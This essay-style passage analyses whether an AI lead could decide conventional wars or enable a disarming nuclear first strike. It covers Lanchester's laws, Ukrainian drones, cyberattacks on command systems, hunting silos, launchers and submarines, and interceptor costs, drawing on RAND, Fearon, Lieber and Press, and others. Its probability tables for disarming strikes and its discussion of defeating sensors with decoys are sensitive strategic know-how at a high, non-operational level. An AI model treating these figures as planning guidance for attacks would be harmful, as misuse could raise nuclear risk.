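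The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) takes the ninefold advantage from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet fighter had about that edge over the American P-51. It suggests this is roughly the most one side can expect against a sophisticated opponent. Under the square law, a threefold advantage in numbers would cancel it.

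RAND argues that AI makes it cheaper to field a large force. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit or life support, and its owner can store it for years like a missile because no pilot has to practise in it. RAND estimates that for the price of one Chinese J-20, a modern fighter with a pilot, a country could buy 4.7 robotic fighters similar to the experimental American XQ-58. At equal spending, each J-20 would have to be 22 times as effective as a robot to break even under the square law, which is far above RAND's suggested ceiling, but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law.

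AI could push combat towards either law. Drones that share what they see can all attack the same target, which is the situation the square law describes. If jamming cuts the links between them, each drone has to fight whatever it meets, and the linear law becomes a better approximation.

Analysts have had little success fitting either law to daily losses in large battles such as Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943. The equations leave out terrain, surprise, retreat and reinforcements. They also treat effectiveness as a fixed property of a weapon, but in Biddle's simulations the same American force lost two vehicles or almost 50 depending on what the Iraqis had done before it arrived. Lanchester's laws are useful for seeing how much an argument about drones depends on concentrated fire, but they are too unreliable to predict a war over Taiwan.

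### How much better decisions would help

A state with AGI could also make better decisions about how to use the weapons it has. Weisiger doubts that this would bring easy victories, because a competent enemy avoids being predictable. The enemy can use what game theorists call a mixed strategy, choosing at random among several options so that no single response always works. For example, a general with one armoured reserve might toss a coin to decide whether to place it in the north or the south. An AGI that plans the attack without seeing the reserve would run into it half the time, just as often as a mediocre human planner would.

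James Fearon makes a similar argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. If a general tosses a coin in private to decide where to send the reserve, an AI cannot predict the result. Once the general gives the order, however, the reserve has to drive there, and good sensors might see it on the road. Randomness therefore protects a plan only while the forces carrying it out stay hidden, which may not be long on a battlefield full of drones.

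Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany's plan worked because Allied generals misjudged where the main attack would come. If they had understood sooner and sent their forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. An AGI might have identified the plan as Germany's best option, but it would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots, since current AI is impressive at solving problems but also makes basic reasoning errors. An enemy would have good reason to look for these blind spots.

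The argument is persuasive when the two sides have similar forces and the result depends on outguessing the enemy. It matters less when one side has enough drones to attack in the north and the south at once. Weisiger accepts that an AGI could do things on the battlefield that people cannot, such as overwhelming a local defence with a swarm. But many of the benefits of speed would arrive well before AGI, so a rival slightly behind in AI would have them too. Weisiger expects a wider gap between militaries that use AI well and those that do not, but smaller gains against an advanced military that lacks only AGI.

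AI also cannot give every commander all the information. The RAND study predicts that militaries will keep mission command, in which senior officers set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not. Better AI would make both more capable, but it would not let one machine run the whole war from the capital, particularly if the enemy is jamming the radios.

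### Finding, hiding and the advantage of defence

Better sensors could matter more than better planning. If an attacker could see every tank and launcher, most of the defences that Weisiger relies on would fail. The RAND team expects the fog of war to persist, and perhaps get worse, because the side that hides can use AI too. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would run deception continuously by steering decoys, broadcasting fake radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite is overhead. The enemy might then see all the real tanks but be unable to tell them apart from ten times as many fake ones.

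The study also argues that combining reports from many sensors is mathematically hard, because it requires working out which reports refer to the same object, and the number of possible combinations grows extremely fast with the number of reports. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that always solves it exactly in a reasonable time. But computers routinely find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, and an attacker does not need a perfect picture to sink most of a fleet. The study's more practical point is that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have.

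Fearon guesses that better targeting would favour defence in conventional war once more than one state has AGI. Attackers expose themselves when they cross ground to take territory, while defenders can stay hidden and shoot at whatever moves. Attackers can use the same sensors to find defenders and keep them under fire, but Fearon sees no reason why AI should help them do this more than it helps defenders hit advancing troops. Weisiger agrees that well-supplied defensive positions could become even harder to take.

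If they are right, an American lead in AI would be most useful for stopping an attack. A Chinese invasion fleet, for example, would consist of large metal ships on open water, where they could not dig in. The same lead would be much less useful for landing American troops on the Chinese coast.

Fearon thinks better targeting could help an aggressor seize territory while only the aggressor has it. His example is China disabling American forces in the Western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He proposes protecting conventional missiles the way nuclear weapons are protected, by putting them on submarines, bombers and trucks that keep moving. The United States would need time to do this, so the fielding delays could matter as much as the technology.

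### Ukraine and the case for massed drones

Those who expect massed autonomous weapons to decide wars can point to how fast drones have changed the fighting in Ukraine. Armies have experimented with drones since the First World War, but an essay in The Republic of Agora (2025) describes their use in Ukraine, and in the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, as having grown so much that it changed the nature of the fighting. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Washington think tank SCSP, goes further and describes a move from wars fought with machines to wars between machines. It defines military superiority as "the velocity of adaptation". On that view, a force that can change its software and tactics overnight would easily defeat one that takes years to buy new equipment.

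Autonomy has become practical in Ukraine because it helps drones withstand jamming, which can break the radio link between most small drones and their pilots. By mid-2026 many Ukrainian drones could steer themselves for the last few hundred metres after losing the link. Ukraine also builds drones that fly up to 600 miles without satellite navigation by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite images. These drones, and the ones Ukraine smuggled deep into Russia and used to attack airfields in 2025, did not require anything close to AGI.

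Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce the same kind of change on a much larger scale. Robots would build factories that build more robots, and the leader would have billions of drones. The leader would then be ahead in both quality and numbers, so the rival would have little chance under either of Lanchester's laws. This is a better argument for a decisive advantage than the Gulf War, but it depends on the leader automating its industry well before its rival does.

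So far, Ukraine's experience supports Weisiger at least as much. Each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and with nets, which are cheap and need no software. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. Weisiger concludes that an army using AGI would need a constant supply of new equipment and could fight only as fast as its factories allowed. If it started with 10,000 excellent drones, lost 500 a day and built 100, it would run out in 25 days, while a rival with 5,000 mediocre drones could keep fighting indefinitely if it replaced all its losses.

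Cheap drones may therefore help the state with more factories, which need not be the one with better AI. That would be a problem for the United States, because China currently builds much faster. The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* argues that if adversaries field autonomous systems sooner and produce more of them, American periods of superiority will shrink and then erode as a war goes on. The RAND team expects the advantage to go to whichever side reorganises best around expendable machines, and is not sure this will be the United States.

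The 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia is a closer test of what a large AI lead would do than the war in Ukraine, where neither side has one. Fearon credits Azerbaijan's early use of drones with helping it to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, which Armenian forces had held. That shows that a lead in a new weapon can win a war over territory. But it is little guide to how China or the United States would fare, because either would have far more money, industry and time to respond.

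### Cyberattack on conventional forces

Cyberattack is the main way an AI lead might matter without factories. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down the armed forces of a state that lacks superintelligence, and that a lead of months might be enough. An attacker would first break into the networks that carry orders, targeting data and supply requests. It would stay hidden until the war began, then disable the networks while its own forces moved. A few hours of confusion could give an invasion fleet time to cross a strait.

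Cyberattacks have not decided a war so far. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities against Ukraine, but as Weisiger notes, it did not disable Ukrainian society. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that past failures may be a poor guide because a shortage of human experts has most limited the strategic results of cyber operations, and AI could remove this limit. If a team of twenty excellent hackers can prepare attacks on a few networks in a year, a hundred thousand equally skilled AI agents might prepare attacks on most of the networks an army uses.

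Defenders can use the same agents to find and fix flaws. The RAND team thinks AI could eventually favour defence by writing software with far fewer flaws. An attacker now needs only one flaw among millions of lines of code, so removing most flaws helps the defender more. But the defender's AI becomes a target too, and whoever takes over an AI that guards a network has access to everything on it. CSET concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favours cyber offence or defence, because attackers and defenders have many different goals.

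Weisiger also argues that no AI can reliably get into an air-gapped system, meaning one with no connection to any network. This is more reassuring for nuclear missiles than for conventional forces. A missile can sit in a silo for years without any outside communication, but a drone fleet constantly needs orders, maps and new software. An army that follows SCSP's advice and updates its weapons overnight also gives an intruder a way to reach all of them at once.

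If both sides can penetrate each other's systems, according to Fearon, neither will trust its own. When a radar fails, its operators will not know whether the enemy caused it or a cable came loose. This uncertainty makes complex operations riskier to start, which he thinks could slightly discourage war. But if only one side can clear intruders out of its own networks while disabling the enemy's command and targeting systems, its conventional forces could become much more powerful, at least in the short run. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. Such a one-sided cyber advantage seems the most plausible way for a short AI lead to win a conventional war, because it takes the least time to build.

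The advantage would probably not last, because engineers can restore networks and units can fall back on radios, couriers and orders agreed in advance. Before the defender recovered, the attacker would have to seize something the defender could not retake, such as a port or an airfield. It would also have to attack without a full rehearsal, because a rehearsal would give the plan away.

### Victory without conquest

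Even if all of this went in the leader's favour, the leader could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Goldstein and Salib imagine a country whose AGI flies millions of combat drones, each as skilfully as Erich Hartmann, the German fighter ace of the Second World War. They find it easy to believe that such a country would win any conventional fight, but deterrence would still protect the homeland of a rival whose nuclear arsenal survived.

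Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection a nuclear arsenal gives. The country has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, a state like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another one. Now its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and vastly better conventional forces, but these don't make it any safer for American troops to invade.

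The leader could still win wars elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win more proxy and regional wars and to start more of them. They think this could increase warfare around the world without much increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war, as long as the leader does not invade states with intact nuclear arsenals.

The boundary between a regional war and a war over a vital interest is not always clear, and Taiwan may be a vital interest for China. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear standoff to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing a conventional war can turn it into a nuclear standoff. If American drones sank a Chinese invasion fleet, Beijing would have to decide whether Taiwan was worth a nuclear threat, and Washington would have to guess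 Beijing's decision before using the drones.

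## Destroying a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used

A state that is losing a conventional war can still threaten nuclear war, so an AI lead would decide much more if the leader could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons first. Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to do at the same time:

- stop the rival from launching on warning
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
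- destroy its silos
- intercept any missiles the rival still manages to launch
- overcome the nuclear taboo, which is the deep reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all

Good interceptors would lower the standard for the rest, because they could stop a few weapons that the attack missed. Pimpale argues that cost rather than physics has kept all six out of reach, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) studied much of the same technology in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* and found several limits that more spending would not remove.

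### How reliable the strike would have to be

Suppose the rival has 200 launchers in separate places, and the attacker destroys each one with probability p. On average, 200 × (1 − p) launchers survive. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that none survives is p^200.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
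|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.974% | 0.05 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of destroying all 200 launchers, the attacker needs about a 0.9997 probability of destroying each one, or roughly one failure in 3,900 attempts. Firing several warheads at each launcher could achieve this if the warheads fail independently. If each warhead has a 90% chance of success, four together have a 99.99% chance, and 800 warheads would have a 98% chance of destroying all 200 launchers.

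But that calculation assumes the warheads fail for unrelated reasons. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) explained that they would often fail for the same reason. If an attacker's map puts a missile field 20 metres south of its real position, every warhead aimed at that field will land 20 metres too far south. Random errors average out over 2,000 warheads, but an error they all share does not, so the result of the whole attack is harder to predict than the calculation implies.

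Shared errors can make a perfect strike more likely than independent errors would. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the attacker's target-recognition software has a serious flaw that makes it miss 40 of the 200 launchers, and that otherwise the strike works perfectly. On average two launchers survive, the same as if each had an independent 1% chance of surviving, but the chance that none survives is 95% instead of 13%. When the strike fails, the attacker faces 40 surviving launchers. Extra warheads could not raise the chance of complete success above 95%, because the attacker would aim them only at places where the software had identified launchers.

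The attacker therefore needs to know how likely such a flaw is, but testing provides only limited evidence. In 1983, a new American missile had 25 to 30 flight tests at first and then five to ten a year. Thirty successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the missile works at least 90% of the time. Showing 99.97% reliability with the same confidence would take about 11,700 successes in a row. Test conditions also differed from those of war. American test warheads came down over a Pacific lagoon with some of the calmest weather in the world, and nobody had ever tested a silo against a nuclear explosion.

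Bunn and Tsipis calculated how these uncertainties would affect a Soviet attack on 1,000 American silos, with two warheads aimed at each. The attack would be expected to destroy 72% of the silos. If accuracy, reliability, explosive power and the strength of the silos all turned out somewhat worse for the attacker than expected, and the explosions interfered with later warheads, the figure fell to 45%. The weapons in this calculation are obsolete, but a planner today would still have to consider the worst plausible result as well as the expected one.

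Leaders differ in how sure of success they would need to be before striking. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) describes optimists who think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. Under the break-even formula given earlier, however, a strike with a 95% chance of success is worthwhile for any prize worth more than about a twentieth of the damage that failure would bring.

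### Silos

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case that nuclear arsenals are becoming vulnerable. The models in their 2017 article, which they summarise in International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, give a warhead from an American submarine about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. The odds rose because missile guidance improved and submarines' own positions could be determined more exactly. Lieber and Press conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate an arsenal of 200 silos. One warhead per silo would leave about 20 intact, so such a strike would need several warheads per silo, with few errors shared among them.

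In a 2018 exchange of letters, the physicist Rachel Carr and the engineer Thomas MacDonald accepted the point about accuracy but thought it had limited strategic importance, because only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos and both had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. Lieber and Press replied that hardened shelters also protect aircraft, mobile missiles and command posts. China has since built large silo fields, so the vulnerability of silos now matters to a third country.

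AI could improve accuracy further by speeding up work on sensors. Fetter and Sankaran expect navigation based on quantum sensors to become practical within 10 to 20 years. Warheads that used it and could also manoeuvre at the end of their flight might land within a few metres of their targets without satellite signals. An attacker that is ten times as accurate can use a warhead a thousand times less powerful to destroy the same target. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this reduction in power would cut the deaths from an attack on American silos from 1–7 million to 10,000–40,000.

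Pimpale thinks lower casualties could overcome the nuclear taboo, and expects a full disarming strike to kill only tens of thousands of people. But Fetter and Sankaran's low estimate covers only strikes on silos. Bomber bases and deeply buried command posts would still require powerful warheads, so a full attack would kill several million. Some of the weapons might not need to be nuclear. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warn that technologies able to achieve what once required nuclear weapons create incentives to strike first.

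A silo therefore no longer offers much physical protection against an accurate warhead, but its owner can still launch the missile before the warhead arrives.

### Launch on warning

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Satellites detect the heat of its engines soon after launch, and radar confirms the attack later. Leaders then have to understand the warning and decide how to respond, and missile crews have to receive the order and carry it out. Pimpale points out that an attacker could defeat the whole process by delaying any one step long enough.

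AI could help cause such a delay by finding flaws in warning systems. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take these systems over completely, but might confuse them or make leaders doubt their warnings. Leaders already have reason to doubt them, because the systems have given false alarms before. In 1980 the American national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telephoning the president about hundreds of incoming missiles when he learned that the alarm was false. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a missile launch.

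An attacker can also shorten the warning without any help from AI. Missiles from a submarine near the coast may arrive in about ten minutes. Hypersonic gliders reach their targets only a few minutes sooner than ordinary long-range missiles, but radar detects them much later because they fly low through the atmosphere. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that in one case an American president would have 2 minutes instead of 14 to decide after radar confirmation. The president could gain time by relying on satellites alone, since a glider is hot enough for them to track.

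AI probably could not hide the heat of several hundred rocket engines, and it cannot tell an attacker whether a president who has not yet decided will launch before the warheads land. The Reagan administration deliberately kept Soviet planners uncertain about whether it would launch on warning. In 1997 a White House official said that American policy was to wait for detonations. Russia announced in 2024 that it might use nuclear weapons if it had reliable information about a massive launch, and a Chinese military document also allows a launch before enemy warheads land. Pimpale suspects that all three countries would wait for at least one explosion. If he is right, silos are more vulnerable than official policy suggests, but an attacker that relied on his guess would risk losing its own cities.

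### Mobile launchers

Missile trucks survive by moving, so an attacker has to know where each truck is when the attacking weapons arrive. Lieber and Press note that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, and that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved greatly since then. AI could search the resulting images much faster than people can.

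Ordinary camera satellites are not enough because they can see the ground only in daylight and without heavy cloud, conditions that hold about 30% of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases and found that all four were visible at once for less than 1% of the year.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but watching a whole country with it has been expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could image a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. Commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, but each one scans about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the large satellites in the 2007 study. The cost of watching a given area has therefore fallen much less than the price of a satellite,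 so the lower price supports Pimpale's argument about cost less than it seems to. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could still provide persistent coverage.

The software must then recognise the launchers. There are so many other vehicles that mistaking only 0.01% of them for missile launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would have looked like an ordinary lorry from the outside. An attacker could avoid some of this difficulty by following each launcher from the moment it left its base, instead of picking it out of traffic. But it would lose track if the launcher entered a tunnel or passed through a gap in coverage.

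Even perfect tracking leaves the problem of flight time. A mobile launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 30 kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight. The attacker could strike every place the launcher might have reached, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several dozen warheads for each launcher that could choose between roads, or thousands for 100 launchers. The attacker could instead send the missile new directions during its flight. The United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles, partly because an enemy might interfere with the signal. A state that wanted this ability would have to develop and deploy new missiles.

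The problem is much easier in peacetime, because Russia and China keep most of their launchers in known garrisons. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most technically feasible kind. But governments also have the least reason to attack then. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks few leaders would deliberately choose such an attack. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first, but by then the launchers would probably have left their garrisons.

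### Submarines

A missile submarine is easy to destroy once an attacker finds it, but it has a very large area of ocean to hide in. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia.

Pimpale proposes finding submarines from space. Under some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect, and satellites with lasers might detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that the radar method would work for searching. A fast submarine near the surface makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. When the radar scans large areas, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 kilometres an hour) at a depth of 100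 metres makes no detectable waves. Better software could extract a weak signal from noise, but the crew can remove most of the signal by going slower and deeper.

Magnetic sensors are limited by range, because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance. A sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to detect a submarine from ten times as far away. Today's ordinary sensors can detect a well-protected submarine from a few hundred metres. If engineers could filter out natural changes in the Earth's magnetic field, the best quantum sensors might extend this to a few kilometres, or to 10 kilometres at the theoretical limit.

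If sensors could detect a submarine from 5 kilometres away, constant coverage of the American patrol area would take millions of floating sensors. Scanning it once a day would take about 10,000 drones in the air at all times, or 100,000 under water. The smaller number is comparable to the number of commercial aircraft in flight at any moment. A state with automated factories might be able to build that many drones, which partly supports Pimpale's argument about cost. But a daily scan would not be enough for a strike, because a submarine moving at 5 knots can travel about 220 kilometres before the next scan.

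The attacker would therefore have to follow each submarine after finding it. Pimpale agrees that satellites could reveal positions only temporarily, and expects underwater drones to track the submarines from there. Fetter and Sankaran think such a drone would need a nuclear reactor, because no other power source would let it match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. A relay of cheaper drones might also work, but only if some were already waiting wherever the submarine went.

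Some submarines are safer than others. Saperstein, a physicist, wrote in 2018 that no improvement in sensing consistent with the known laws of physics could prevent a devastating retaliation by submarines. Lieber and Press answered that the United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected more narrowly that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines were becoming vulnerable. These claims are compatible. The Cold War record shows that a more capable navy can track a rival's submarines, and Lieber and Press expect Russian and Chinese submarines to find it harder to hide than American ones. Sensors for a narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, would also be far easier to build than sensors for a whole ocean.

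The attacker may also have few submarines to find, since most countries keep only some of theirs at sea in peacetime. If five are at sea, a 95% chance of destroying them all requires about a 99% chance of destroying each one, which is much less demanding than the chance required for each of 200 launchers. But a single surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy the attacker's largest cities.

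### Cyberattack on command and communications

An attacker that could stop launch orders from reaching the crews would not have to find every weapon before the war began. Nuclear command systems have had serious flaws. In the 1990s the US Defense Department discovered an electronic back door that outsiders could have used to send launch orders to American submarines. More recently, the department found critical weaknesses in the new Columbia-class submarines and Sentinel missiles. AI agents that search for such flaws continuously would presumably find more.

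The usual protection is an air gap, meaning that the system has no outside connection. Fearon recommends making air gaps much stricter, but they can fail. The Stuxnet program damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz uranium plant in 2010 even though the plant was air-gapped. A command system also can't be isolated entirely, because submarines and missile trucks have to receive orders by radio. For those links, Fearon suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes.

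The printed tables would matter most if AI found a way to break the encryption. Suppose a submarine's safe contains a sheet of long random numbers, headquarters has the only other copy, and an order counts as genuine only if it includes the next number on the sheet. No advance in mathematics would let an AI calculate that number, because no formula produced it. The attacker would have to steal the sheet or bribe someone who had seen it.

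This protects against forged orders, but an attacker planning a disarming strike mainly wants to block real ones. It could jam the radio or disable the computers that handle the message, without breaking any code. Breaking the encryption might also reveal where the launchers were going, which would help the attacker more in finding the weapons than in taking control of them.

AI can also strengthen the defender's software. It could help write machine-checked proofs, in which a computer verifies each step of the argument that a program has a certain security property. Writing such proofs by hand is slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Nuclear command software seems well suited to the method, since it has a narrow purpose and its owners have good reason to keep it small. But each proof covers only the properties its writers specify. A proof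 that a program cannot crash from a memory error would not rule out a faulty chip, a disloyal technician or false data from a sensor.

The attacker also can't easily tell whether its cyberattack will work, because testing it on the real system might reveal the attack. Fetter and Sankaran therefore doubt that a government would start a nuclear war because it had cyber weapons, though one that had already decided to attack might use them to improve its chances. They suggest that sophisticated cyberattacks may work only once, when nobody expects them. Before invading Ukraine, Russia disabled modems on a satellite network that Ukraine relied on, but Ukraine still organised a strong defence, and later attacks on satellite systems in that war were cruder.

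Even if an attack on command succeeded, its effects would be temporary. The missiles and their crews would still be there, engineers would start repairing the system, and officers could try other radios or send messengers. Fearon concludes that the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, likewise predicts that an attack on command would give the attacker minutes or hours to hunt for the remaining weapons. That time would be most useful against silos, whose positions the attacker already knows, and much less useful against a submarine it had been unable to find for months.

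Cutting off the leadership might not prevent a launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could transfer launch authority to officers in a bunker if they lost contact with the country's leaders. An attacker that cut off those leaders could therefore leave the decision to officers who had just received strong evidence that a war had begun.

### Complexity, decoys and the missing test

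Fearon's main objection is that the strike as a whole cannot be fully tested. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended on the same day, and he does not see how even superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success without a full test. It could build better simulations, but nobody would have data from a comparable strike to check them against.

An attacker can test some parts of the strike in peacetime. Its navy can check whether it can track enemy submarines by following them for a year without attacking. It can also practise finding real missile trucks by satellite during the rival's exercises, although the rival may hold back its best decoys for a war. The attacker cannot test whether the rival would decide to launch, or how all the parts would work together. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest against a leader who needs near certainty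 and can wait. It is weaker against one who believes nuclear war is about to start anyway, because that leader would compare a risky first strike with being struck first.

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist makes a stronger claim, which Fearon reports and largely accepts. A disarming strike requires matching reports from many sensors. This problem, called sensor fusion, also complicates conventional targeting. Geist argues that it is computationally intractable, possibly even for quantum computers, and that the defender can make it arbitrarily hard by adding decoys. On this view, better AI would not help much, because no computer could do the calculation in time.

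The mathematics does not quite show this, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still have good approximate answers, as in conventional war. The attacker also may not need to solve the whole problem. If it faces 500 possible targets, 50 launchers and 450 decoys, it could attack all 500 without working out which are real. It would need enough weapons to do so, and a state with automated factories might have them.

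Geist's claim is even more convincing here than it would be for a conventional war. An approximate answer that gets 99% of the launchers right would be excellent against an army, but it would miss two out of 200 nuclear launchers. The defender can also choose decoys and movements that the attacker's software handles badly. Researchers have shown that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make recognition software misidentify it. The same changes often fool other programs, and whoever makes them doesn't need to know how the software works. A 2020 study defeated 13 proposed defences against such tricks. AI has improved greatly since then, but an attacker would need to know that its software had no such weakness left.

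Missing information is a more basic limit than computing power. A sufficiently good AI may learn to tell a decoy from a launcher if they look different in the sensor data, but no amount of computing will help if they look exactly the same. Success would then depend on building a sensor that measures something the decoy does not imitate, such as the launcher's weight.

The 1991 Gulf War shows why learning during a war may come too late. The American Patriot system failed to intercept Iraqi missiles properly because they broke up as they fell, which its designers had not expected. Engineers made eleven changes to the software before it worked. An AI could probably write such changes in minutes, but only after the failure appeared, and in a disarming strike the missiles that revealed it might already be heading for the attacker's cities.

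### Which arsenals are most exposed

The difficulty varies greatly between rivals. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher has a 90% chance of destroying them all if the rival has ten, but only a 13% chance if it has 200. Lieber and Press expect technology to widen the gap between strong and weak nuclear states, because rich countries can afford to keep their forces hidden while poorer ones with small arsenals will struggle to. They agree with Carr and MacDonald that countermeasures can defeat attempts to find nuclear weapons. Their argument is therefore weaker for China, which has the money and the AI to develop such countermeasures.

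*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar ranking. It takes superintelligence seriously and argues that a large lead might make a disarming strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk. The essay considers small nuclear states much more exposed than China, whose own AI industry would let it keep improving its forces. Russia has a huge arsenal but very little AI industry, so it might be safe at first and fall behind later.

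The size of the AI lead matters as much as the size of the arsenal. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. If the lead were six to nine months, roughly the US lead over China in late 2026, the rival would reach the same level of AI before the attacker finished building its satellites and drones.

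## Stopping the missiles that survive, and the defender's countermeasures

A first strike does not have to destroy every weapon if the attacker can shoot down the missiles that survive. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads, the strike destroys 95% of them on the ground, and interceptors stop 90% of the rest. On average, 15 warheads survive the strike and 1.5 reach their targets. Each warhead has a 0.5% chance (5% × 10%) of surviving the strike and getting past the interceptors. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, the chance that none arrives is 0.995^300, or about 22%.

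| Destroyed on the ground | Intercepted | Average arriving | Chance none arrives | Chance at most two arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 15 | Less than one in a million | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 50% | 7.5 | 0.05% | 2% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 22% | 81% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.15 | 86% | More than 99.9% |

Interceptors make the strike easier, but it is still difficult. For a 95% chance that no warhead arrives, a strike without interceptors can fail against at most one warhead in about 5,800. With interceptors that stop 90% of the surviving warheads, it can fail against at most one in about 580.

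### How much damage a government would accept

In the first example, a president who would not risk a single city has a 22% chance of success, while one who would accept the loss of two cities has an 81% chance with the same weapons and the same AI.

The case for striking also depends on whether the attacker still gets what it wants after losing a city. Suppose each warhead that arrives destroys one city, and the president simply compares average gains and losses. The prize would have to be worth almost seven cities to justify the strike if a single arrival made the attacker lose the prize, but only 1.5 if the rival has to surrender anyway because it has no weapons left.

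Chinese leaders have long assumed that threatening to destroy a few cities would be enough to deter an adversary. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany, according to Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026). In the example, the chance that four or more warheads arrive is about 6.5%.

These figures depend on the warheads failing independently, and many would not. According to *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026), a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. If the attacker missed that submarine, interceptors that stop 90% would let about ten warheads through. The interceptors could also fail together, because a decoy that fools one will probably fool the others.

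After a large strike, the surviving crews might have damaged radios and no clear orders, so they might launch only a few missiles at a time, which would help the attacker. Strategists call this a "ragged retaliation", and Lamb and Grego list it among the smaller attacks that some experts want a limited missile defence to stop.

### What an interceptor costs and what a missile costs

An attacker that relies on interceptors must be able to afford more of them whenever its rival builds more missiles. The *cost-exchange ratio* is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. The attacker then has to spend $10 for each $1 its rival spends, so the rival can overwhelm the interceptors just by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still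 cost $1 million, the attacker would spend only 10 cents for each of the rival's dollars.

That is a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall for military hardware in general, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

The example also assumes only one interceptor per missile. If each missile releases nine decoys that look like its warhead, and the attacker fires two interceptors at every object, it needs 20 interceptors per missile, which cost $2 million at $100,000 each. Even after the hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors, the rival would have the advantage again if its nine decoys together cost less than $1 million.

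An interceptor can avoid the decoys by hitting the missile during its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when the engines are still burning and the missile has not yet released anything. To reach a missile that early, the interceptor must already be close to the launch site, which for a large country such as China means it must be in orbit.

### Golden Dome in 2026

The United States is trying to build such a system. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, which he soon named Golden Dome. The order calls for weapons on land, at sea and in space to protect the country, its allies and its forces abroad from ballistic missiles, hypersonic gliders, cruise missiles, aircraft and drones, including those of Russia and China.

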